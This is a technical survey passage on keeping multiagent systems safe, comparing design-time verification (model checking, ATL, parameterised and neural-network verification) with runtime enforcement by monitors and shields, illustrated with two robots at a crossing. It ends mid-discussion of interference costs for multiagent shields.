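# Runtime enforcement and design-time verification for safety in multiagent systems

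## Safety properties, monitors and enforcers

A multiagent system consists of several agents, such as robots, vehicles or programs, that choose their actions separately in a shared environment. Actions that would be harmless alone can therefore cause harm in combination. Engineers have two broad ways to keep such a system within a safety requirement. In design-time verification, they prove before deployment that every possible execution of a model of the system meets the requirement. In runtime enforcement, they attach a component, the enforcer, that watches the system as it runs and changes its execution when it would otherwise break the requirement. Much of the vocabulary for comparing the two comes from work on single programs, notably in computer security and hardware design.

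### Two robots at a crossing

Robot A shuttles between west and east, robot B between north and south, and their paths cross at a single cell. At each step, each robot either goes through the cell to the other side or waits. A joint state combines the states of both robots, such as (west, north). There are four of these, plus a fifth in which the robots have collided. A joint action consists of both robots' actions at the same step, with A's written first. Of the four joint actions, (go, go), (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait), only (go, go) is unsafe.

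Each execution produces a trace, a sequence of joint states or joint actions. A specification is the formal statement of the properties that the system must satisfy. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. An execution that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. The specification for the crossing is the set of all traces in which (go, go) never occurs.

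Alpern and Schneider sorted properties into two classes that Leslie Lamport had first described in 1977. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. "Never (go, go)" is a safety property because nothing the robots do later can undo a collision. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P. "Each robot eventually crosses" is a liveness property. Two robots that have waited for a thousand steps have not yet violated it, because either could go next. If they wait for ever, they violate it but still satisfy the safety specification, so a safety specification alone does not adequately describe a working system.

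Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "B waits until A has gone, and A does go" has a safety part (B does not go before A has) and a liveness part (A eventually goes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement turns it into a safety property. For example, "each robot crosses within ten steps" is a safety property because it has been violated once any robot goes ten steps without crossing.

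*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix as a finite trace all of whose extensions violate the property. At the crossing, the trace (wait, go), (go, wait), (go, go) is a bad prefix. Every violation of a safety property begins with a bad prefix, while a liveness property has none, so a tool that has only a finite part of an execution can establish that a safety property has failed but never that a liveness property has.

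### A verifier, a monitor and an enforcer at work

Suppose both robots are programmed to go if the cell is empty. The cell is empty at the start of every step, so both go. A verifier, the tool that carries out design-time verification, explores every joint state reachable in a model of the two programs. Here it finds (go, go) at once and returns that single step as an error trace. For properties in general, a verifier has to look for an infinite loop that shows the violation. Kupferman and Vardi showed how to look for bad prefixes instead when the property is a safety property. This requires only a simple search through reachable states and gives the engineer a finite error trace.

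The engineer now changes the programs so that A goes on odd steps and B on even ones. Starting from (west, north), the robots pass through (east, north), (east, south) and (west, south), and after four steps they are back where they began with A's turn next. These four steps repeat forever and none of them is (go, go), so the property always holds in the model. The proof assumes that the robots' clocks stay synchronized, and the robots will collide if B's clock slips by one step.

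A monitor checks the current execution against the specification without changing it. *An Unexpected Journey* (Ferrando, 2019), a thesis on monitoring multiagent systems, contrasts this with model checking, the automatic form of verification, which examines all executions of a model. Ferrando's monitors return one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or inconclusive. For the crossing, the verdict can never be "satisfied", because any safe trace might still continue with (go, go). It stays inconclusive until both robots go at once, and then becomes "violated". The monitor can then start a recovery routine, which at a crossing means towing the robots. Ferrando lists as the monitor's main disadvantage that it cannot prevent the wrong execution.

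An enforcer receives the same requests before they take effect. When A and B both ask to go, it intervenes, for instance by holding B back so that the resulting trace is (go, wait).

### The enforcement loop

An enforcer observes each step that the agents are about to take, decides whether it would violate the specification, and intervenes if so. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, first formalized this process, with mechanisms that monitor a program and terminate it when it is about to break a security policy. Schneider uses a security automaton, a state machine that runs alongside the program and checks each step before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, the step proceeds and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the mechanism terminates the program. Schneider's first example forbids sending messages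 after reading a file and needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The crossing needs one state, with transitions for the three safe joint actions and none for (go, go). The rule that B must not go before A has gone would need two.

Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. They can base their decisions only on the steps taken so far. Because the program might stop at any moment, they cannot allow an unacceptable beginning even if later steps could correct it, and they must reject any unacceptable execution after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property.

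Some safety properties cannot be enforced by a mechanism that works by stopping the program. For example, a rule that nobody may lack access to a resource for more than a set number of seconds is a safety property, but stopping the program cannot enforce it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, stopping the program is enough. The difference is between controllable actions, which the enforcer can prevent, and actions it can only observe. A robot's go action is controllable as long as the enforcer can hold the brakes, but the enforcer can only observe the passing of time or a pedestrian walking into the cell.

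Schneider names two further conditions. The target must not be able to corrupt the automaton, so the robots must have no way to write to the enforcer's memory. The automaton's inputs must also cover every way of performing the controlled action. Schneider was concerned about programs with many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find. At the crossing, a robot could enter the cell without issuing a "go" by rolling backwards down a slope.

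### Kinds of intervention

Halting is the crudest response. If the enforcer shuts both robots down on the first (go, go), it prevents the collision but also stops all their other work. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003; journal version 2005) widened the range of responses by treating a monitor as an editor of the stream of actions. Its truncation automaton can only halt the program, much like Schneider's. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can also add actions that the program never issued. The edit automaton can halt, drop and add.

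At the crossing, suppression drops B's "go" and B stays put until its next command. Insertion is most useful where doing nothing is dangerous, as with a robot that keeps rolling until it receives a stop command. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind another travelling at 50 km/h. The car's faulty controller issues a command to accelerate after 1 second, and the enforcer delays it to 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown to 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap drops below 100 metres again with no command pending, so the enforcer inserts one to hold the speed. At 9 seconds it suppresses another command to accelerate, and at 10.67 seconds it inserts one to decelerate.

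Some systems cannot halt or delay their outputs. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues consider hardware that must produce an output at every tick, where an enforcer can only replace a wrong output with a right one immediately. They call such an enforcer a shield, and a tool generates it automatically from the specification, a process called synthesis, so that it is correct by construction. Their example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green lights together, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. If the controller outputs two greens with no emergency vehicle approaching, the shield leaves the highway green and turns the farm road red.

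An enforcer can also act before the agents choose, by removing options. On the research page *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, the computer scientist Sebastian Junges describes shielding as the problem of determining which actions the enforcer can allow, given the trace observed so far, while still guaranteeing the specification. When agents choose separately, the enforcer can exclude the pair (go, go) only by removing "go" from one robot's options. If B may only wait on this step, the safe pair (wait, go) is also excluded, and the crossing stays empty whenever A waits. Replacement avoids this loss because it acts on both choices together, but it makes one of the robots do something it did not choose.

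Ligatti and colleagues set two standard requirements for any of these mechanisms. Soundness requires that all observable output obey the property, and transparency requires that the mechanism preserve the meaning of executions that already obey it. An enforcer that holds both robots forever is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks executions that obey the property. An enforcer that changes (go, go) to (go, wait) and leaves everything else unchanged is both sound and transparent.

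What an enforcer can achieve depends on how strictly transparency is defined. The strict definition requires it to output legal actions in lockstep with the program's requests. Ligatti and colleagues proved that under this definition, in a system where any sequence of actions is possible, enforcers that can suppress and insert actions enforce exactly the safety properties, as do enforcers that can only halt the program. An enforcer that edits a bad beginning which could still have become legal has already broken lockstep. The looser definition requires only that the output be equivalent to the original, and here editing does help. Suppose that users must log in with authentication, and that a plain login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton can drop the plain login, which is redundant if an authenticated login follows. If none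 follows, the output still contains no forbidden login.

Transparency does not restrict how an enforcer corrects unsafe executions. When both robots ask to go, (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait) are all sound and transparent corrections. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield deviates from the original output only if necessary and as little as possible. This rules out (wait, wait), which overrides two robots when overriding one would be enough, but it does not determine which of the other two to choose. The traffic-light shield always settles such ties in favour of the highway, so if the faulty controller kept requesting two greens, the farm road would never get one.

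### Two questions about time

The contrast between design-time verification and runtime enforcement combines two separate questions, when the reasoning happens and when the constraint on behaviour takes effect. Engram and Ligatti (2020), in *Through the Lens of Code Granularity*, observe that it is common to classify enforcement mechanisms by the time at which they operate. But one mechanism can operate at two times. In software fault isolation, which Schneider discusses, a tool edits a program before it runs, inserting checks that prevent illegal memory references during execution. There are four common combinations of answers to the two questions.

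| Position | When the reasoning happens | When the constraint takes effect | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the whole system | Before deployment | Before deployment | A verifier proves that taking turns never leads to (go, go), and nothing intervenes afterwards |
| Compute a shield in advance | Before deployment | During the run | A synthesis tool works out the safe joint actions for every joint state, and the shield applies the stored answer at each step |
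| Compute corrections while the agents run | During the run | During the run | The enforcer predicts where the requested moves lead and searches for a safe alternative when they lead to a collision |
| Verify only the enforcer | Before deployment for the enforcer, during the run for the agents' actions | During the run | Engineers prove that the rule "hold B if both ask to go" never lets (go, go) through, whatever programs the robots run |

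The traffic-light shield belongs in the second row because Bloem and colleagues construct it by solving a safety game, in which one player tries to keep the system in safe states forever, whatever the other does. The enforcer for the following car belongs in the third because it computes its corrections from the speeds and distances it measures. The fourth row overlaps with both. Bloem and colleagues point out that engineers could certify a shield, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the complex design behind it. Engineers could do the same with an enforcer that searches for corrections during the run, provided that someone can prove that everything it lets through is safe.

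Reasoning about a program before it runs can also let an enforcer permit more at run time. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must close all its open resources before it exits. A program with an open resource violates this policy until a later step closes the resource, so an automaton that can only halt the program cannot strictly enforce the policy on arbitrary programs. If a tool has first inserted a closing action at every exit, the automaton can let the program continue with a resource open, because the resource is certain to be closed before the program exits.

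## The case for verifying the system before deployment

The first position is to prove the whole system safe before deployment and then run it without an enforcer. Its main attraction is that a verifier covers every execution of the model, including those too rare to turn up in any test. *Combine Model Checking and Runtime Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) points out that testing and simulation can find errors but cannot show that none remain. Monitoring is not exhaustive either. Verification also lets engineers discover a possible collision and repair the program before a real one happens.

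Verifying a system before deployment also avoids the delay that runtime checks can add. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) measured that delay on swarms of eight drones flying outdoors. Each drone repeatedly computed a box containing every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds and broadcast it to the others, which compared it with their own boxes. One check took about half a second, mostly for the radio broadcast.

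There are also requirements that no monitor can check, such as that it must always remain possible for both robots to cross, whatever has happened so far. If the robots are standing still, a monitor cannot tell whether they could still move, because it observes only what they did. The verifier has a model of all the joint states and can search it for a sequence of moves that gets both robots across. The model also includes the programs' internal variables, such as the robots' clocks, which may go wrong before any robot makes a visible mistake.

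### Searching the joint states of the crossing

Model checking, which *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) traces to two 1981 papers, automates this search. For the programs in which A goes on odd steps and B on even ones, the engineer writes each program as a state machine with four states, one for each combination of side (west or east) and clock (odd or even). Pairing the two machines gives 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, and the collision is a seventeenth. The programs determine the transitions between these states, since both robots act and both clocks advance at every step.

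Starting from (west, north) with both clocks at odd, the checker reaches only four of the 17 states, the cycle already described. The collision is not among them, so the search proves that the system cannot reach it from this start.

Now suppose the engineer doubts the clocks and adds a second possible transition to each joint state, in which B's clock sticks and shows the same value at the next step. After one step the checker has two possible states, and after two steps it has four. Two of those four lead straight to a collision. Because the checker recorded how it first reached each state, it can trace a path back to the start and return it as a counterexample:

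| Step | Joint state | A's clock | B's clock | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (west, north) | odd | odd | (go, wait) |
| 2 | (east, north) | even | even | (wait, go) |
| 3 | (east, south) | odd | even | (go, go) |

B's clock stuck during step 2, so B went again when it was A's turn. One repair is to replace the clocks with a single token. Only the robot with the token may go, and after crossing it sends the token to the other robot in a message that may arrive any number of steps late. The checker now finds no collision, because the robots can never both hold the token. If the engineer also asks whether each robot eventually crosses, the checker returns a path that ends in a loop where the message never arrives and both robots wait forever. The engineer learns before deployment that the repaired system prevents collisions but may stall.

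### What one robot can force

These searches take both programs as given. Often the engineer controls only A, and B belongs to somebody else. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, is a language for asking what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. For the crossing, one such question is

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬collision

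The double brackets enclose the group, here A alone. G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true if A has a strategy that guarantees no collision ever occurs, whatever B does. A strategy is a rule that picks A's next action from what has happened so far. The formula is true at the crossing because A can wait forever.

A cannot guarantee on its own that it will get across, because B might go at whichever step A does. Together, A and B can ensure that both cross safely. So A's engineer can guarantee safety alone, but needs some agreement with B's engineer to guarantee that A gets any work done.

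To check the formula, the tool uses a model in which both robots choose freely. It begins with the four safe joint states and deletes any state in which A has no action that keeps the system inside the set for every possible action of B. It repeats this until there are no more states to delete. At the crossing, A can keep the system inside the set by waiting, whatever B does, so the tool deletes no states and the formula holds in all four.

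Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's algorithm for checking ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The crossing has four safe states with four joint actions each, so it has 16 transitions. Ferrando and Malvone give the problem's complexity as P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Checking is much harder for the extended logic ATL*, in which a group's goal can be any combination of temporal conditions, for instance that B crosses infinitely often if A does. *Reasoning About Strategies* gives its complexity as 2EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. If agents remember the past but see only part of the system, even checking ATL is undecidable.

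### State explosion

The polynomial bound applies to a model that lists every state and transition, and that list grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four robots on a 5 by 5 grid have 25⁴ = 390,625 joint positions. If each robot can stay put or move in one of four directions, there are up to 625 joint actions in each position and about 244 million transitions, which is still manageable. Fifty robots on a 50 by 50 grid have 2,500⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, joint positions, even without clocks or messages in the model.

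Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote that symbolic model checkers of the time could handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. Five robots on the 50 by 50 grid already produce more than 10¹⁵ states. Tools and computers have improved since, but handling a thousand times as many states makes room for only about one more robot.

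Advocates of verification therefore try to avoid listing the states. Symbolic model checkers represent a whole set of states with one formula. At the crossing, with clocks that never stick, "the two clocks agree" describes 8 of the 16 joint states that precede a collision. It is true at the start, every step preserves it, and no collision can follow from a state in which it is true. These three facts prove safety, and would still prove it if each robot had a thousand positions instead of two. A condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step is called an inductive invariant. The hard part is finding one, and some systems have no short description of their reachable states.

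Another remedy is abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details the specification does not need. The merged model must keep every behaviour of the original, so a proof about it also holds for the original, but a counterexample may result only from the merging. Because a collision on the grid involves only two robots, an engineer could model one pair at a time and let the other 48 robots affect that pair in any way. The 1,225 pairs have 6.25 million joint positions each, or under 8 billion in total. But if a pair avoids colliding only because of how the other 48 behave, the abstract model will contain collisions that the original does not.

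### Proving a property for any number of agents

In many systems the number of agents is not fixed at design time. Parameterised verification aims to provide one proof that covers all sizes. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists three established approaches: abstracting the system to a finite model, proving that it belongs to a well-behaved class of infinite systems, and finding a cutoff. A cutoff is a number c such that the property holds for c agents exactly when it holds for every larger number, so checking the system with c agents is enough.

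Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that small cutoffs exist for systems of identical agents in which each action involves either a single agent or all of them at once. The cutoff is the number of different agents that the specification mentions. This is because an additional agent can always copy the moves of one already there, so it neither blocks the others nor lets them do anything new.

In one example, robots move forward on separate tracks, each with a position sensor that may be wrong by one. A robot halts when its sensor reads 3 or more, and should come to rest between positions 2 and 4. The requirement is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is within that region. A robot "knows" a statement if the statement is true in every reachable joint state that looks the same to that robot. Ordinary model checking could not build the model for 90 robots within an hour. The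 requirement involves two robots, so the cutoff, the number of robots that must be checked to cover all larger systems, is 2. Checking two robots took under 0.1 seconds and proved the requirement for any number.

The restriction to this class matters because the problem is undecidable in general. The robots in the example do not get in each other's way, but a rule like "go only if no other robot is in the cell" would make one robot's options depend on another's state, which the class does not directly allow. Broader classes can have cutoffs, but *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) warns that these may be too large to be useful in practice. In one of its examples, no process can reach a certain state unless the system has at least 16 processes. For broadcast protocols, in which one process can send a message to all the others at once, the cutoff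 can grow faster than any tower of exponentials in the size of the process.

### Controllers that are neural networks

Many agents now act on the output of trained neural networks, so the engineer has no readable program to turn into a small state machine. The agents' positions and speeds also vary continuously. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) nevertheless proves, for neural controllers in simulated platoons, that each vehicle stays out of a set of unsafe states (safety) and eventually settles in a goal region (progress).

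They did this by training further networks to act as a certificate. For safety, each vehicle i has a function hᵢ that is negative in unsafe states and positive in safe ones. Its rate of change must satisfy

dhᵢ/dt ≥ μᵢ₁h₁ + μᵢ₂h₂ + … + μᵢqh_q

where q is the number of vehicles, only i and its current neighbours contribute to the sum, and the weights on the neighbours are never negative. Suppose that hᵢ falls to zero while the other functions are zero or more. Vehicle i's own term vanishes, the remaining terms cannot be negative, and so hᵢ cannot fall any further. No vehicle that starts in a safe state can leave the safe set. A second function for each vehicle, which shrinks as the platoon approaches its goal, establishes progress in a similar way.

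A verifier for neural networks then searches for a state that violates one of these conditions. If it finds one, Zhou and colleagues add that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and retrain, repeating the process until the verifier finds no violations. On a workstation with a 24-core processor and two graphics cards, training and verification took about 37 minutes for three vehicles and about two hours for six. With 30 vehicles, the process did not finish within the time limit.

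Zhou and colleagues also report results for 30 and 300 vehicles, which they obtained without extra computation by reusing the three-vehicle certificate. These results are less well supported than the ones they verified directly. Their theorem on reuse requires a map that matches each vehicle of the new platoon with a different vehicle of the verified one, and no such map exists when the new platoon is longer. The extension therefore also assumes that every vehicle in a long platoon is in the same local situation as some vehicle in the short one, and that the certificate conditions still hold when many such situations are chained together. This is plausible if vehicles react only to near neighbours, but the theorem as stated does not establish it.

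Networks with memory are harder to verify, because their next action depends on everything they have seen. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, translated the networks, the environment and a fixed number of time steps into one set of constraints, and a solver searched all possible paths for a violation. They tested teams of two and four agents over at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Verifying properties with no time limit is undecidable in general, but Hosseini and colleagues proved some of them by finding inductive invariants. For example, they proved that a single agent keeps a pole balanced for ever.

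Others accept a weaker result. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that calculating exactly how much of a network's memory space leads to bad actions is #P-hard, and so infeasible for any sizeable network. They instead estimate the amount by sampling, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. For a team, they report the estimate for the worst agent. This suits a requirement that each agent can meet or break on its own, but not the crossing, where "go" is a bad action for one robot only if the other goes too.

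In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied simulated drones that search for targets on a 20 by 20 grid and exchange messages. They trained a decision tree, which is easier to check than a network, to imitate each drone's network, and achieved 97.9% agreement for teams of five. They then checked the trees in pairs with a probabilistic model checker, which took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. A pair has about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ conceivable states, but only about 160,000 are reachable, so a raw count of states can greatly overstate the work.

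For five drones, the checker calculated a 0.3% probability of collision, below the permitted 1%. The original networks had collisions in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal can prove much less about the networks. Their bound adds H × ε to the calculated probability, where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the fraction of decisions on which a tree disagrees with its network. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, this adds 4.2, so the bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For seven drones, they put the worst-case error at 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 in total. They describe this as leaving the result well below the threshold, but the error alone exceeds the permitted 1%. Their evidence that the networks are safe is therefore the simulation, and they advise combining offline verification with runtime monitoring.

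Current methods can therefore verify only a handful of learned agents together, unless the system's structure allows a small proof to replace a large one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists multiagent systems, networks with memory and long time horizons among the remaining challenges.

### The gap between the model and the system

The standard objection to verifying a system in advance is that it proves things only about a model, and the real system may do things the model leaves out. The proof that turn-taking is safe was correct, for example, but the robots would still collide if a clock stuck. Phillips and colleagues argue that limitations in vehicle hardware can break design-time assumptions, as their own flights showed. Their original Python code was too slow for the drones' computers, and the radios were too unreliable for a centralized scheme.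 They also surveyed 330 papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to robot swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment, which means few researchers have been in a position to notice such failures.

One answer is to include the possible failure in the model, as the engineer did with the sticking clock, so that the proof holds whether or not the clocks stick. This works only for failures that somebody has thought of, and it makes the model larger.

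When the uncertainty is about a quantity, such as how fast a vehicle brakes, verifiers can require a margin. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for certificates that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a chain of agents. Verifying a learned approximation of a vehicle's behaviour does not automatically verify the vehicle, so the researchers compare the approximation with the true behaviour on a grid of sample points and take the largest error, ε̂. Because the error could be larger between grid points, they increase the bound to ε = ε̂ + ½(L + L̃)|Δ|, where |Δ| measures the grid spacing, and L and L̃ limit how quickly the true and approximate behaviour can change. If the certificate's condition holds for the approximation with a margin of at least ε times the corresponding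 limit for the certificate, it also holds for the true behaviour. The proof depends on L, which has to come from physical knowledge of the vehicle, and on the vehicle staying within the range of conditions that the grid covers.

Advocates can also reply that runtime methods rely on models too. In the experiment by Phillips and colleagues, each drone computed its own box from a simplified equation of motion and an assumed GPS error, and a wrong assumption could make the box too small. However, a runtime method can start each prediction from a fresh measurement, which a proof made in advance cannot use.

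That difference suggests using a proof to show that the system is safe under certain assumptions, and a monitor to check those assumptions during the run. Ferrando and Malvone describe a tool that generates such a monitor from the same abstract description of the environment that the model checker used. They also cite a 2014 position paper with the motto "model check what you can, runtime verify the rest". At the crossing, the monitor would compare the two clocks before every move. In the counterexample, the clocks first disagree after step 2 and the robots collide at step 3, so the monitor would raise the alarm in time, provided something could then stop one of the robots.

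## The case for a shield computed in advance

A monitor that detects two clocks drifting apart is useful only if something can then hold a robot back. Advocates of shielding make that component, a shield generated from the safety specification, the main safeguard and leave the agents unverified.

Bloem and colleagues say engineers may leave a design unverified because it is too complex or because it contains another company's parts, for which they have no source code. Their traffic-light controller might coordinate with other junctions, read car sensors and adjust to the weather, but the rules that prevent a crash fit on a few lines. The tool generates the shield from those rules alone, so the controller's size doesn't matter, and engineers can replace the controller without generating a new shield. In *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer (2019) also contrasts a large, highly optimized controller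 with a short specification that covers only the critical aspects.

A shield can also deal with faults that appear after deployment, because it replaces an unsafe output whatever caused it. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* that hardware failures and human mistakes can disrupt even a fully verified system.

Generating the agents themselves from a specification would be more ambitious, but it requires a complete specification, which Bloem and colleagues say can be as hard to write as the program. With several agents, the problem is also undecidable except for a few restricted ways of connecting them, as Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) note in *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*.

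### Generating a shield for the crossing

In the crossing described so far, a shield can wait until both robots ask to go and then hold one of them. With heavier robots, the shield must intervene earlier. Suppose a parked robot ordered to go is rolling at the next step and at the edge of the cell at the step after that. It then passes through the cell and parks on the other side. Once it is rolling, further orders have no effect. Suppose also that a sensor in the cell has to reset, so the cell must stay empty for one step after each passage.

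The tool first turns the specification into an automaton, much like Schneider's security automaton. Here it has two safe states, "clear" and "just used", and an error state. If one robot passes through a clear cell, the automaton moves to "just used", and after an empty step it returns to "clear". If both robots pass at once, or either passes when the cell has just been used, it moves to the error state and stays there.

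Next, the tool combines the automaton with a model of how the robots move. Each robot is parked, rolling or at the edge, which gives nine combinations, and each of these can occur with the cell clear or just used. The product therefore has 18 states plus an error state.

The tool now treats the product as a safety game. One player, the shield, picks a joint action at every step. The other player, the environment, decides whatever the model leaves open. The shield wins if the play never reaches the error state. To find out where it can win, the tool starts with the set W₀ of all safe states and computes smaller and smaller sets:

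Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have a joint action leading back into Wᵢ whatever the environment does

In the first round the tool deletes six states from which the next step is an error whatever orders are given. In one of them, both robots are at the edge of a clear cell. In the other five, the cell has just been used and at least one robot is at the edge. In the second round the tool deletes four more states, because every joint action from them leads to a state it has already deleted. Both robots are moving in all four. If both are rolling, for example, both will be at the edge one step later. The third round deletes nothing, so the tool stops.

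The eight remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can keep the system safe for ever. The tool then reads off the allowed actions, which are those that are certain to lead to a state in the winning region:

| Phases of the two robots | What the shield allows |
|---|---|
| Both parked | Any joint action except (go, go) |
| One rolling, the other parked | The parked robot must wait |
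| One at the edge, the other parked | The parked robot may go or wait |

Two rolling robots have not broken any rule yet, but no order can stop them, so the shield has to intervene before they start.

So far, the robots' movements have not depended on the environment. If the floor may be wet, a robot ordered to go may slide straight to the edge. The eight states stay the same, but the last row of the table changes. If B starts while A is at the edge, B may reach the edge just as A leaves the cell, and would then pass through before the sensor has reset. The shield must therefore make B wait in this case too, even when the floor is dry.

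*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) works through a similar case with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield is computed from a game with 602 states. It blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, since six more litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

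They prove that a system with a shield built this way never violates the specification as long as the real environment does only what the model permits. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that the shield could no longer prevent. If the environment ever does something the model excludes, the game counts as won, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Shielding therefore has the same kind of gap between model and reality as design-time verification, but its model has to describe only how the robots move, not how their programs decide.

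### What happens after a correction

After a shield overrides an output, the design and the shield may call for different next outputs. In Bloem and colleagues' traffic light example, one rule is that both lights must be red before green passes from one road to the other. They planted a bug that makes the controller switch straight from green on the farm road to green on the highway if the last car leaves the farm road at a particular moment.

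When that happens, the shield could keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it keeps the farm road green and the controller keeps requesting green for the highway, the shield has to override it again, because the lights have not both been red yet. If it turns both lights red, it can pass on the controller's output at the next step. A shield is k-stabilizing if its output differs from the design's for at most k consecutive steps after a violation, including the step of the violation. The shield that turns both lights red is 1-stabilizing, and the tool generated it in a fraction of a second.

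The tool has to achieve this without knowing which legal output the faulty design should have produced. It therefore builds a monitor that, after a violation, tracks every state that some legal output would have led to. The monitor drops a state when a later output is inconsistent with it, and registers a second violation only when none of the remaining states fits. The tool combines this monitor with a counter for the k steps and a record of whether the shield is currently deviating, then solves a larger safety game in which the shield also loses if it deviates outside the recovery period. It tries k = 1 first and then larger values. If a second violation occurs during the recovery period, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its deviations short.

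Following sets of possibilities can make synthesis time grow exponentially with the number of states in the automaton for the critical rules, though the size of the design does not affect it. Bloem and colleagues tested rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. Synthesis took 65 seconds for a set of rules with 15 automaton states and 242 seconds for one with 18. It did not finish within an hour for three other sets, which had between 12 and 23 states. Bloem and colleagues do not consider this a major concern in practice, because critical rules usually need far fewer states.

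For some specifications, no value of k works. Humphrey and colleagues met this problem with an unmanned aircraft that flies between numbered waypoints on the orders of a human operator and a planning program. One rule requires the aircraft to leave a restricted zone within two steps. The planner orders it to stay at waypoint 12, inside the zone, and the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner still assumes the aircraft is at 12 and next orders it to 13, which cannot be reached directly from 15. The shield has to choose another waypoint, and the aircraft is again not where the planner assumes it is. One violation can therefore make the shield deviate from the planner's orders indefinitely.

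Humphrey and colleagues introduced admissible shields for such cases. When recovery can be guaranteed within some number of steps, an admissible shield guarantees it in the fewest steps possible. Otherwise, it picks a correction that ends the deviation as soon as possible for at least some future behaviour of the design. For example, if the aircraft is at waypoint 14 but the planner places it at 13, the shield can catch up as soon as the operator orders the aircraft to stay at 13. An admissible shield can also handle new violations during recovery. Its safety guarantee is as strong as before, but how soon it hands back control depends on the operator and the planner, neither of which is expected to work against it.

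### Removing options or replacing choices

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the agent a mask, a list of the safe actions, before the agent chooses, and post-posed if it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. Both kinds use the same winning region W. An action is safe in state g if it leads from g into W.

The choice between a mask and a post-posed shield matters most for agents that learn from rewards. With a mask, the agent learns with only safe actions available. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. While the agent is still learning, though, the engineer has to decide how to reward it when the shield replaces its action. If the agent gets the reward for the substitute, unsafe choices may become part of its best policy because they carry no penalty. If it is penalized, it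 learns to avoid them, but not with certainty. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in either case. They also suggest letting the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

Separate masks for several agents can rule out more than the one safe pair of actions already lost at the crossing. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem with the same structure in which each agent's mask permits an action only when it is safe against everything the other might do, which leaves only the pair corresponding to (wait, wait). Recovering the lost pairs without a central component is a separate problem.

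### Choosing which agent to correct

Minimum interference does not determine which robot to hold when both ask to go, and neither does the winning region. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who presented their work as the first to construct shields for multiagent systems automatically, settle the matter with an interference cost. The designer assigns a cost to every possible difference between what the agents chose and what the shield outputs. Their boolean cost is 1 for any intervention, and their counting cost is the number of agents whose action the shield changes. A designer can also make some agents more expensive to correct than others. If A carries urgent goods, for instance, holding A might cost 3 and holding B might cost 1:

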